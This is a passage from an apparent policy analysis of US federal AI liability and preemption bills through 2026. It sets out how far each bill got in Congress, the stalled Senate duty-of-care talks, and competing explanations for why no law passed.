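A federal ceiling can be stricter than state law. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day. A developer that hid an incident for 100 days after the deadline could owe up to $100 million, whereas California's maximum for failing to report is $1 million per violation.

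The FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state law would leave gaps where its thresholds are higher than the states'. The bill requires a safety plan only from developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. A company that earned $600 million and trained a frontier model after spending $700 million on AI would already need a plan in California, and would need one in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from 2028. The federal bill would not require a plan from that company and would bar the states from requiring one.

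ARI questioned the timing because the federal system depends on a market of licensed auditors that would take years to build, while the bar on state law would take effect immediately and, unlike the bar in the June draft, never expire. ARI also worried that courts might apply a clause about catastrophic risk to state safety laws for patients and consumers. The savings clause for generally applicable laws would not protect a state statute written only for medical AI, although the rules for deployers might.

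In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of changes that would make section 9(b) a floor, so the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

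Courts would then have to decide what "more protective" means. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days. But New York counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any theft. If the final bill kept the 15-day deadline, New York's rule would require faster reports but cover fewer incidents. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might uphold or reject all of New York's rule. A court that compared them clause by clause could keep New York's deadline for thefts that lead to death or injury and apply the federal rule to other thefts.

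| Text | Ordinary state injury claims | State frontier statutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, section 304 | Survive | Survive |
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | Mostly survive, though defendants could contest them | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Executive Order 14365 | Survive | Survive unless a court strikes them down |
| White House framework | Survive, except perhaps where someone else misused the model unlawfully | Probably fall |
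| Great American AI Act draft | Survive | Unenforceable for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Survive | Fall, unless "new" protects existing ones |
| FRONTIER Act as revised in November | Survive, if Trahan keeps the savings clause | Survive where more protective |

The RISE Act remains the clearest threat to injury claims, because it would bar them directly in return for disclosure.

### What a patchwork costs

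In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, supported the case for a ceiling with an estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

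Very little of the estimate, then, consists of savings on compliance. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for each dollar the economy produces, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output. The estimate holds only if state laws would slow AI adoption enough to reduce output by that much, and preemption would reverse the effect. If state laws reduced output by a tenth as much, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent.

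Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. That is a lot for a small company to follow, but the count does not separate laws on political deepfakes from duties on developers, and most companies will never train a frontier model. Frontier developers have less reason to complain, because the three state statutes follow one template and a company can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each rule.

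Schruers's best example is that some states require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information that could prove them. A company cannot resolve this contradiction by following the strictest rule. He expects some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, and small firms would be affected most.

Differences in injury law are a weaker argument for a ceiling. Carmakers have sold the same models in fifty states for a century under fifty versions of negligence and product liability, and of the federal texts, only the RISE Act, and perhaps the White House framework, would change this for AI. A floor on frontier safety would not solve the age-verification problem. Congress would have to write a rule on age checks that overrides conflicting state laws, which it could do while leaving every other state law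 in place.

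## How far each proposal got in Congress

By December 2026 none of the proposals on liability for advanced AI had become law, so no federal floor or ceiling was in force. Most of the bills got no further than referral to a committee. The table gives the last recorded official step for each proposal.

| Proposal | Last step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) | Referred to Senate Commerce; lapsed January 2025 | June 14, 2023 |
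| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Subcommittee hearing | September 12, 2023 |
| Romney-led framework | Published for comment | April 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Referred to Senate Commerce; lapsed January 2025 | December 19, 2024 |
| RISE Act | Introduced | June 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Introduced | July 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to Senate Judiciary | September 29, 2025 |
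| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced | September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Approved by Senate Judiciary | April 30, 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Discussion draft | March 18, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | July 23, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced by its sponsors | October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | October 7, 2026 |
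| Cantwell framework | Published | October 7, 2026 |

Any bills of the 119th Congress that are not law by January 3, 2027 will lapse too.

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held the hearing on their framework. The witnesses were Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist Bill Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, all three agreed that AI needed regulation and called the framework a good start, but wanted Congress to do more.

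The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, had five sponsors and no action after its referral, according to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2025). Its status was still "introduced" at the end of August 2026. An unrelated bill in the previous Congress, S. 2293, had the same short name. That bill concerned how federal agencies use AI, and a Senate committee reported it, according to govinfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*.

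The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions, went further than any other bill in the table. After the committee vote, Senator Katie Britt asked the leaders of both parties to help pass it quickly on the floor, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In mid-September, three other AI proposals were competing for time: a "kill switch" bill from Senator John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Hawley. None had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

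### The floor request of December 13, 2023

S. 1993, the bill to withdraw Section 230 protection from generative AI, is the only 2023 or 2024 proposal that a senator tried to pass on the floor. While the Senate was working on the annual defense bill, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to take S. 1993 from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately. If nobody had objected, it would have gone to the House without a hearing, an amendment or a recorded vote.

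The Congressional Record (2023), the official transcript of floor debate, contains the whole exchange. Hawley said that 58 percent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 percent had used it for anxiety or mental health issues. He compared AI companies with Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued. He also said that he had asked every company witness at that year's Judiciary Committee hearings whether Section 230 covered AI, and that they all said no.

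If the companies were right, the bill would have changed very little. But a company's lawyers can still raise the defense later, whatever its witness said, and Hawley described the bill as a way to test the companies' answers.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and the Commerce Committee's senior minority member, reserved his right to object. He first said that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or marked it up, although it had reported 22 other bills by then. This was accurate, as the committee had held S. 1993 for six months without acting, and Hawley did not answer the point.

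Cruz also had three objections to the substance of the bill:

- He feared for American investment in AI. He said that investors had put over $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the Chinese figure. He wanted to keep that lead and warned against heavy government regulation.
- He thought Section 230 was too broad but wanted Congress to narrow it one problem at a time. His model was the sex-trafficking bill introduced in 2017, which gained 70 Senate cosponsors, went through committee debate and drew only two "no" votes.
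- He wanted to use the immunity as an incentive. A technology company would keep it only if it did not censor its users, and he feared that a broad repeal would lead to more censorship.

S. 1993 had one cosponsor, Blumenthal, and far less support than the trafficking bill. Cruz's plan to address censorship would not have addressed Hawley's examples, which concerned what a chatbot writes to a child. A company could leave every user's post alone and still run a chatbot that encourages suicide.

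Cruz offered to work with Hawley on the subject and then objected. Hawley then recalled Cruz saying at a Judiciary Committee hearing that the best way to deal with large technology companies might be to let people take them to court, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz said he was still open to using liability in a "focused, targeted way", but did not think it prudent to start "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company".

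Hawley replied that parents would be on equal terms with a giant corporation in court, while lobbyists drowned them out in the Senate. He also said that a parent whose child had received suicidal advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court. No court had decided that, and less than two years later Judge Conway let most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI go ahead.

The bill's official history does not include the request. The government's legislative database, govinfo (2023), lists only the bill's introduction and referral, both on June 14, 2023.

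### The leadership's forums and reports

While Hawley and Blumenthal were holding public hearings, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized a separate series of meetings, the AI Insight Forums. The first took place on September 13, 2023, the day after the hearing on the Hawley–Blumenthal framework. More than 60 senators met business leaders behind closed doors. Kramer Levin reports that some senators criticized the secrecy and Hawley thought the sessions would let monopolists shape the rules in their favor.

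Schumer held nine forums by early December. The sixth, on November 8, covered privacy and liability. The forums were meant to inform senators before the committees wrote legislation, and they had no power to amend or approve bills.

Schumer ran the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. On May 15, 2024, the four published a roadmap for Senate policy on AI. They wrote that "the varying degrees of autonomy in AI products" made it difficult to assign legal liability to companies and their users. They asked the relevant committees to consider whether Congress needed to add or clarify standards for holding developers, deployers and end users accountable for harm, and how to enforce those standards. The group did not choose between negligence and strict liability, propose a right to sue or endorse any pending bills.

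A month later, the Future of Life Institute responded with its own proposals in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). It welcomed what it called the roadmap's emphasis on "the need to" hold developers accountable, a generous reading, since the four senators had asked only whether a need existed. The institute was more critical of their decision to leave the drafting to committees, which it feared would delay any law, especially with an election coming in November.

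The institute wanted different rules for three groups of AI systems:

| System | Rule | What an injured person would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced general-purpose systems | Strict liability, as for an abnormally dangerous activity | That the system caused the harm |
| General-purpose systems somewhat below that level | Presumed negligence, which the developer could rebut | That the system caused the harm, unless the developer showed it had taken reasonable care |
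| Systems built for one field, such as finance | The law that already applies in that field | Whatever that law requires |

The first rule, on abnormally dangerous activities, goes further than the strict liability in the AI LEAD Act because it does not require proof that the product was defective. Courts apply it to blasting with dynamite, so a company whose explosion cracks a neighbor's foundations pays even if its dynamite was flawless and its crew careful. Under this rule, the families of people killed with a toxic gas that a model helped to make would not need to identify a safer filter, but they would still have to prove causation.

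The institute argued that developers cannot anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems and so cannot remove them by taking care. When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. They also consider whether the activity is common, because strict liability is meant for unusual ones. A developer would point out that millions of people use chatbots every day. The institute could answer that its proposal covers developing these systems, which only a few companies do. Courts have rarely extended strict liability to new industries, which is a good reason to ask Congress to do it instead.

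The institute also asked for joint and several liability and for a statement that Section 230 does not protect AI providers. The AI LEAD Act includes a version of joint and several liability. None of the federal bills in the table adopts the institute's rule on dangerous activities.

In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. It published a report with 89 recommendations on December 17, 2024. The members favored regulating AI sector by sector and in small steps. They did not include a chapter on liability, but in the health care chapter they noted how little guidance there was on who is liable for a wrong AI diagnosis, and recommended that Congress support the development of liability standards. The RISE Act, introduced six months later, would have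 made the developer immune in that situation.

Neither report led to a liability law. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV. He wanted the next majority leader to set up a select committee on AI. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. Lau and colleagues report that he had not taken a position on the similar idea of a joint committee of both chambers.

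### Bills that moved further

Several technology bills from the same years got past referral. None would make an AI developer pay compensation to an injured person.

Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), the bill closest in subject to the liability proposals, in November 2023. As introduced, it would have required companies to report to the Commerce Department on AI systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. Companies with the riskiest systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, would have had to certify that they met federal testing standards. The Secretary of Commerce could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, the Secretary could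 also have stopped a company from deploying one of the riskiest systems.

The Commerce Committee, which had never taken up S. 1993, approved S. 3312 on July 31, 2024, apparently by voice vote. The full Senate did not vote on S. 3312 before that Congress ended.

The Kids Online Safety Act, sponsored by Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, reached the Senate floor. It would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. This duty of care resembles the one in a negligence claim, but under the version the Senate considered in 2024, only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it. State attorneys general could enforce some of the bill's other rules. A platform that broke the duty would owe civil penalties, which could then exceed $50,000 per violation.

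On July 30, 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass a larger package that included the Kids Online Safety Act. A House committee approved a different version in September, but the House never voted on it, and the bill lapsed. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in 2025.

In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. It used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill cleared that threshold by only 11 votes. It would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms and would add parental controls for AI chatbots, but it omits the Senate bill's duty of care. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final text, said states could still pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. But Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, warned that companies would use the bill as a shield in lawsuits over harm to children,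 according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). At that point the Senate had not taken up either bill.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, became law on May 19, 2025. Its lead sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar. The Senate first passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, too late for the House to act. After Cruz reintroduced it, the Senate passed it the same way in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2.

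The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. The Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that ignore valid requests. Because the crimes concern publishing, a company does not commit one merely by building a model that generates such an image.

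A victim cannot sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The DEFIANCE Act, introduced by Durbin in the Senate and Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House, would let her sue people who knowingly produce or distribute sexually explicit forgeries of her. She could recover $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected to assault, stalking or harassment, without proving the size of her loss. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in July 2024 and, after it lapsed, again in January 2026.

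| Bill | Enforcer | Sanction | Furthest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Secretary of Commerce | Civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the transaction; ban on deployment | Senate committee, July 2024 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | FTC; state attorneys general for some rules | Civil penalties | Senate, 91–3, July 2024 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Justice Department; FTC | Prison for publishers; civil penalties for platforms | Senate by unanimous consent; House, 409–2; law in May 2025 |
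| DEFIANCE Act | The victim | Damages of $150,000 or $250,000 | Senate by unanimous consent, January 2026 |

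## Explanations for why the federal bills stalled

Most bills fail in Congress, so the failure of the liability bills may not need a special explanation. Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 16,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. Eight of the proposals on advanced AI had become formal bills by the end of July 2026. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming law, there was about an 85 percent chance that none would.

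In September 2026, Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, explained the lack of AI legislation by pointing to Congress's other failures, such as not balancing the budget. He asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026).

The base rate also predicts fairly well how far the bills got. Committees report about one bill in ten, and one of these eight, the GUARD Act, cleared a committee. But that rate includes thousands of bills that nobody expects to pass, whereas several of the AI bills had well-known sponsors, public hearings and bereaved parents as witnesses. The base rate also can't explain why the GUARD Act advanced and the AI LEAD Act did not.

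### Committee chairs and party leaders

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who helps lead the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, told the Associated Press that several AI bills had enough support in Congress to pass. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said. If he is right, even popular bills would stall without a vote until the right chair or leader wanted them to move.

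The early history only partly fits this explanation. Cruz was in the minority when he blocked S. 1993, and Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired the committee that had not acted on it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, put part of the blame on Schumer, who had blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. They argue that his private forums left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. This is a weaker explanation for why the Hawley–Blumenthal proposals stalled, because the two senators held public hearings throughout 2023, including one with the head of OpenAI.

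The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act are a better test, because Hawley sponsored both and both went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in the same Congress. Durbin, his partner on the AI LEAD Act, was the committee's senior Democrat. But Republicans held 12 of the committee's 22 seats, so even if every Democrat had joined Hawley, the vote would have been 11 to 11, and a tie does not report a bill. Blackburn, who also sat on the committee, might have supplied the twelfth vote, since she had copied the AI LEAD Act into her own draft, though she had endorsed its liability rules only as part of a much larger package. If she would have voted for the bill, the decision not to hold a markup kept it from the floor.

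The GUARD Act had more support than the AI LEAD Act, which had five sponsors in all. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reported 12 cosponsors for the GUARD Act in April, including the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee. A committee chair with limited time would choose the GUARD Act even if he had nothing against the AI LEAD Act.

Committee jurisdiction also delayed the bills in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill. Its drafters therefore split it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety duties went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, and Representative Obernolte was still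 hoping for a hearing in November. Splitting the package solved the referral problem for the research and education provisions but did much less for the duties on developers.

### Lawsuits against developers

Another explanation is that the parties disagree about letting injured people sue. Cruz cited the threat of trial lawyers as one reason for blocking S. 1993. Cantwell took nearly the opposite position in 2025 when she criticized the Blackburn-Cruz version of the moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she called it "Section 230 on steroids" because it would give technology companies a new shield against litigation.

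If this explanation is right, bills without private claims should go further than bills with them. The record supports it weakly:

| | Cleared a committee or passed a chamber | Did neither |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a right for injured people to sue | DEFIANCE Act | AI LEAD Act; AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act |
| Creates no such right | Thune–Klobuchar bill; Kids Online Safety Act; TAKE IT DOWN Act; GUARD Act | Romney-led bill; Risk Evaluation Act |

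One of the three bills with private claims moved, compared with four of the six without them. The difference and the groups are small, and the comparison is biased toward the explanation that private claims stalled bills, since most of the bills without them are well known because they moved. A fair test would sort every AI bill from both Congresses by remedy.

The Senate twice passed the DEFIANCE Act, which includes a private right to sue, by unanimous consent. But its defendants are people who make or spread sexual forgeries, and few senators want to defend them. Opposition to liability provisions in other bills may therefore be to lawsuits against AI companies rather than to private lawsuits in general.

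The split is also only partly partisan. Hawley, a Republican, has done more than any Democrat to promote lawsuits against AI developers, and S. 1993 had only one cosponsor when Democrats controlled the Senate.

### Lobbying by AI companies

Hawley blamed lobbyists in the 2023 floor debate. AI companies have lobbied more since then. OpenAI, for example, reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. But federal law requires lobbyists to disclose only their spending and the issues they worked on, not their positions, so the filings cannot show whether a company opposed the AI LEAD Act.

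The companies' public statements do not show simple obstruction. Their witnesses told Hawley in 2023 that Section 230 did not cover AI, and the organized opposition to S. 1993 came from civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks. In June 2026 Altman took to Capitol Hill a plan for federal oversight that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state laws, including the Illinois law, rather than override them. A month earlier, however, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would override state law.

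Congress granted neither of the AI companies' requests, though they should have won at least one if lobbying decided outcomes. Lobbying may still work better for stopping bills, since a lobbyist may need to persuade only one senator or a committee chair. Industry support can even hurt a bill. Semafor reported that Hawley and other Republican critics of technology companies were reluctant to give AI firms anything that looked like a victory.

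### The price of a federal standard

Much of the argument since 2025 has been over what Congress should do about state law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, writes that the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium had the effect of "killing legislative momentum". At the panel that Broadband Breakfast covered, Andy Jung of TechFreedom said that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws.

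One explanation is that industry's allies will not accept federal duties without a ceiling on state law, while their opponents will not accept a ceiling unless the federal duties are strong. This cannot explain the earliest failures, because no state had a frontier statute in 2023 or 2024, and Cruz did not mention state law when he objected to S. 1993. It fits later events much better. When Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor that states could exceed, Obernolte, who had written the bill with her, did not sign on.

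The dispute also divides Republicans. In June, The Texas Tribune (2025) described a rare alliance of Democrats and hardline Republicans against Cruz's moratorium. Every Republican on the Judiciary Committee also voted for the GUARD Act, which leaves more protective state laws in force. Republicans seem willing to let states go beyond a federal minimum when the subject is children, and Trump's order also treated children as an exception.

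### The Trump administration and China

In September 2026 the Associated Press described Trump as a "roadblock" to AI legislation. On September 29 he said he would never "stifle" the technology and that there would be no "second place" in the race with China, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

The bills did no better before the change of administration in January 2025, which suggests that it did not cause the stall. S. 1993 and the Romney-led bill both lapsed while Biden was president, though the Romney-led bill had been pending for only two weeks. Cruz had also cited competition with China against S. 1993 before Trump's return.

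Trump also did not oppose every AI bill, and he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. In March 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that "we have to find a way" to pass a bipartisan AI bill through both chambers (Mueller 2026, *White House doubles down on AI bill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the same event that "inaction is unacceptable". The administration seems to have narrowed the kind of bill that could become law, favoring one that would override state rules and impose few duties. The AI LEAD Act would do nearly the reverse. No public statement shows that the White House asked senators to hold back the AI LEAD Act, so any effect on it is an inference.

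### Disagreement about which harm matters

Reason argues that both parties want to regulate AI but disagree about what to target. It says Republican bills tend to restrict the technology itself, while Democratic bills tend to punish people who misuse it. However, most of the bills it discusses have cosponsors from both parties, so this is a rough pattern at best.

A better version of the argument is that the bills' subjects are too different to hold the same senators' attention. The federal proposals cover self-harm by teenagers, engineered toxins, the use of novels for training and errors in medical scans, and a senator who cares about one has little reason to spend time on the others. On this view, narrow bills with victims whom everyone recognizes should go furthest, which fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the GUARD Act. Reason magazine, which is critical of the GUARD Act, called it the AI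 bill most likely to become law, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 19 days later. The AI LEAD Act covers almost every kind of harm and software, so it gives more senators something to object to.

### The duty-of-care talks of September 2026

Several of these obstacles shrank in the summer and fall of 2026. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. Solender notes that large bipartisan laws now pass most often in response to crises, and cites the gun, semiconductor and infrastructure laws of 2021 and 2022. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press.

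Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill, and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it within days. They had published no text. Reuters described the terms from unnamed aides and lobbyists in two reports, which CNA and Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) carried:

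- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.
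- States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides that after somebody is hurt. Under the reported terms, a cabinet secretary would consider the question beforehand, and the developer would have to supply the proof. Neither report mentions a right for injured people to sue, or makes clear whether the limit on state law would cover ordinary negligence claims. If it did, the families in the gas attack could lose their state lawsuit without gaining a federal one.

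The negotiators and their colleagues disagreed over testing and the bill's scope. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the fight as one over who would run the tests. Cruz wrote on X that the bill was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a much narrower concern than the loss of control that alarmed the researchers. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also posted her concerns on X, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) presents the dispute as one over how far the bill should go.

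Anthropic's objections may also have delayed the bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, an undated summary of a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic put a near agreement on hold. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. This is the most direct evidence that a company affected an AI bill, but it comes secondhand from unnamed sources, and the summary does not establish when the hold began.

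Congress also had little time left to act. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan. The House was due to meet for only one week before the November elections, and Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI before then. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign a new law.

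*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated by that" and explained that the two sides had not agreed on a bill.

The same day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard had to address the "patchwork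 of state laws". He also cited the race with China and warned against legislating in haste.

Although Warner, a Democrat, was pressing for immediate action, he left liability for a later bill. He argued in his speech that if Congress failed to "get safety right", it might miss everything else, and he listed "agent liability" among the things that could follow.

### Which explanations the talks support

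The talks make it less likely that private lawsuits were the main obstacle, since Warner's bill and the reported terms of the Cruz bill both appear to have left them out, and neither advanced. The talks also make disagreement about harm a weaker explanation, at least in its simple form, because senators of both parties agreed that catastrophic risk was worth a law, though they disagreed about which catastrophes to include.

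The gatekeeper explanation fits the House well but not the Senate. The Senate majority leader and the committee chair were writing the bill themselves, so their refusal to act cannot explain the standstill there. In the House, Johnson controlled the floor and committed to nothing after his White House lunch with AI executives on September 29.

Preemption is the best-supported explanation. The reported terms included a limit on state law, and Cruz cited the patchwork of state laws as a reason for blocking Warner's bill. But neither he nor Klobuchar said publicly that preemption had ended their own talks. The testing dispute, Anthropic's objections or the legislative calendar could each have ended them without it.

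Trump's opposition probably mattered too, because a leader has less reason to give scarce floor time to a bill that the president may veto. This is an inference, however, and Thune kept negotiating after Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax.

Democrats may also have had a reason to wait. Semafor reported in June that many of them preferred to act after the election, when they could claim more credit for the result. Klobuchar, their lead negotiator, nevertheless kept saying she wanted a deal in September.

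The documented causes are Cruz's two floor objections and his stated reasons for them, the markup he canceled, the lack of agreement he acknowledged, and Johnson's refusal to schedule anything. Stated reasons may not be the real ones. Claims about lobbying, veto threats and the Judiciary Committee's silence on the AI LEAD Act rest on inference or unnamed sources.

### What the elections change

In November Democrats won the Senate 56 to 44 and took at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That poll is weak evidence of support for any liability bill, because the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a data center's electricity use may have no opinion on strict liability.

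The elections will remove some obstacles and leave others. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Cantwell could get hers back. But Democrats will still need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, up to 31 Republicans in the House. The AI LEAD Act will also lose its lead sponsor, Durbin, who did not seek reelection.

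Disputes over committee jurisdiction also remain a problem. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Cruz also opposed a separate Senate committee, though he told the Associated Press that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

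The new Congress will test most of the explanations, because it changes the chairs and leaves the president in place:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs and leaders | New chairs hold markups on liability bills that got none in 2025 and 2026 | New chairs also leave them alone |
| Division over lawsuits | A bill gains Republican cosponsors after its authors remove the right to sue | A bill with a right to sue AI developers clears a committee with several Republican votes |
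| Lobbying | Successive drafts change to match companies' written requests | A bill that the largest companies publicly support still fails |
| Preemption | Republicans join or leave a bill when its clause on state law changes | A bill with a floor wins enough Republicans to end debate |
| The administration | Both chambers pass a bill and Trump vetoes it | Trump signs a bill with strong duties on developers |
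| Disagreement about harm | Bills on children or weapons pass while general liability bills do not | A general liability bill passes first |
| The base rate | AI bills fail about as often as other bills with similar numbers of cosponsors | AI bills fail much more often than those bills |

The drafts that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune exchanged would be the best evidence of what caused the stall in September 2026. If the clause on state law changed in every version while the rest stayed the same, the cause was probably disagreement over preemption. If the negotiators had settled that clause by early September, the cause was more likely the dispute over testing or the Commerce Department's powers.
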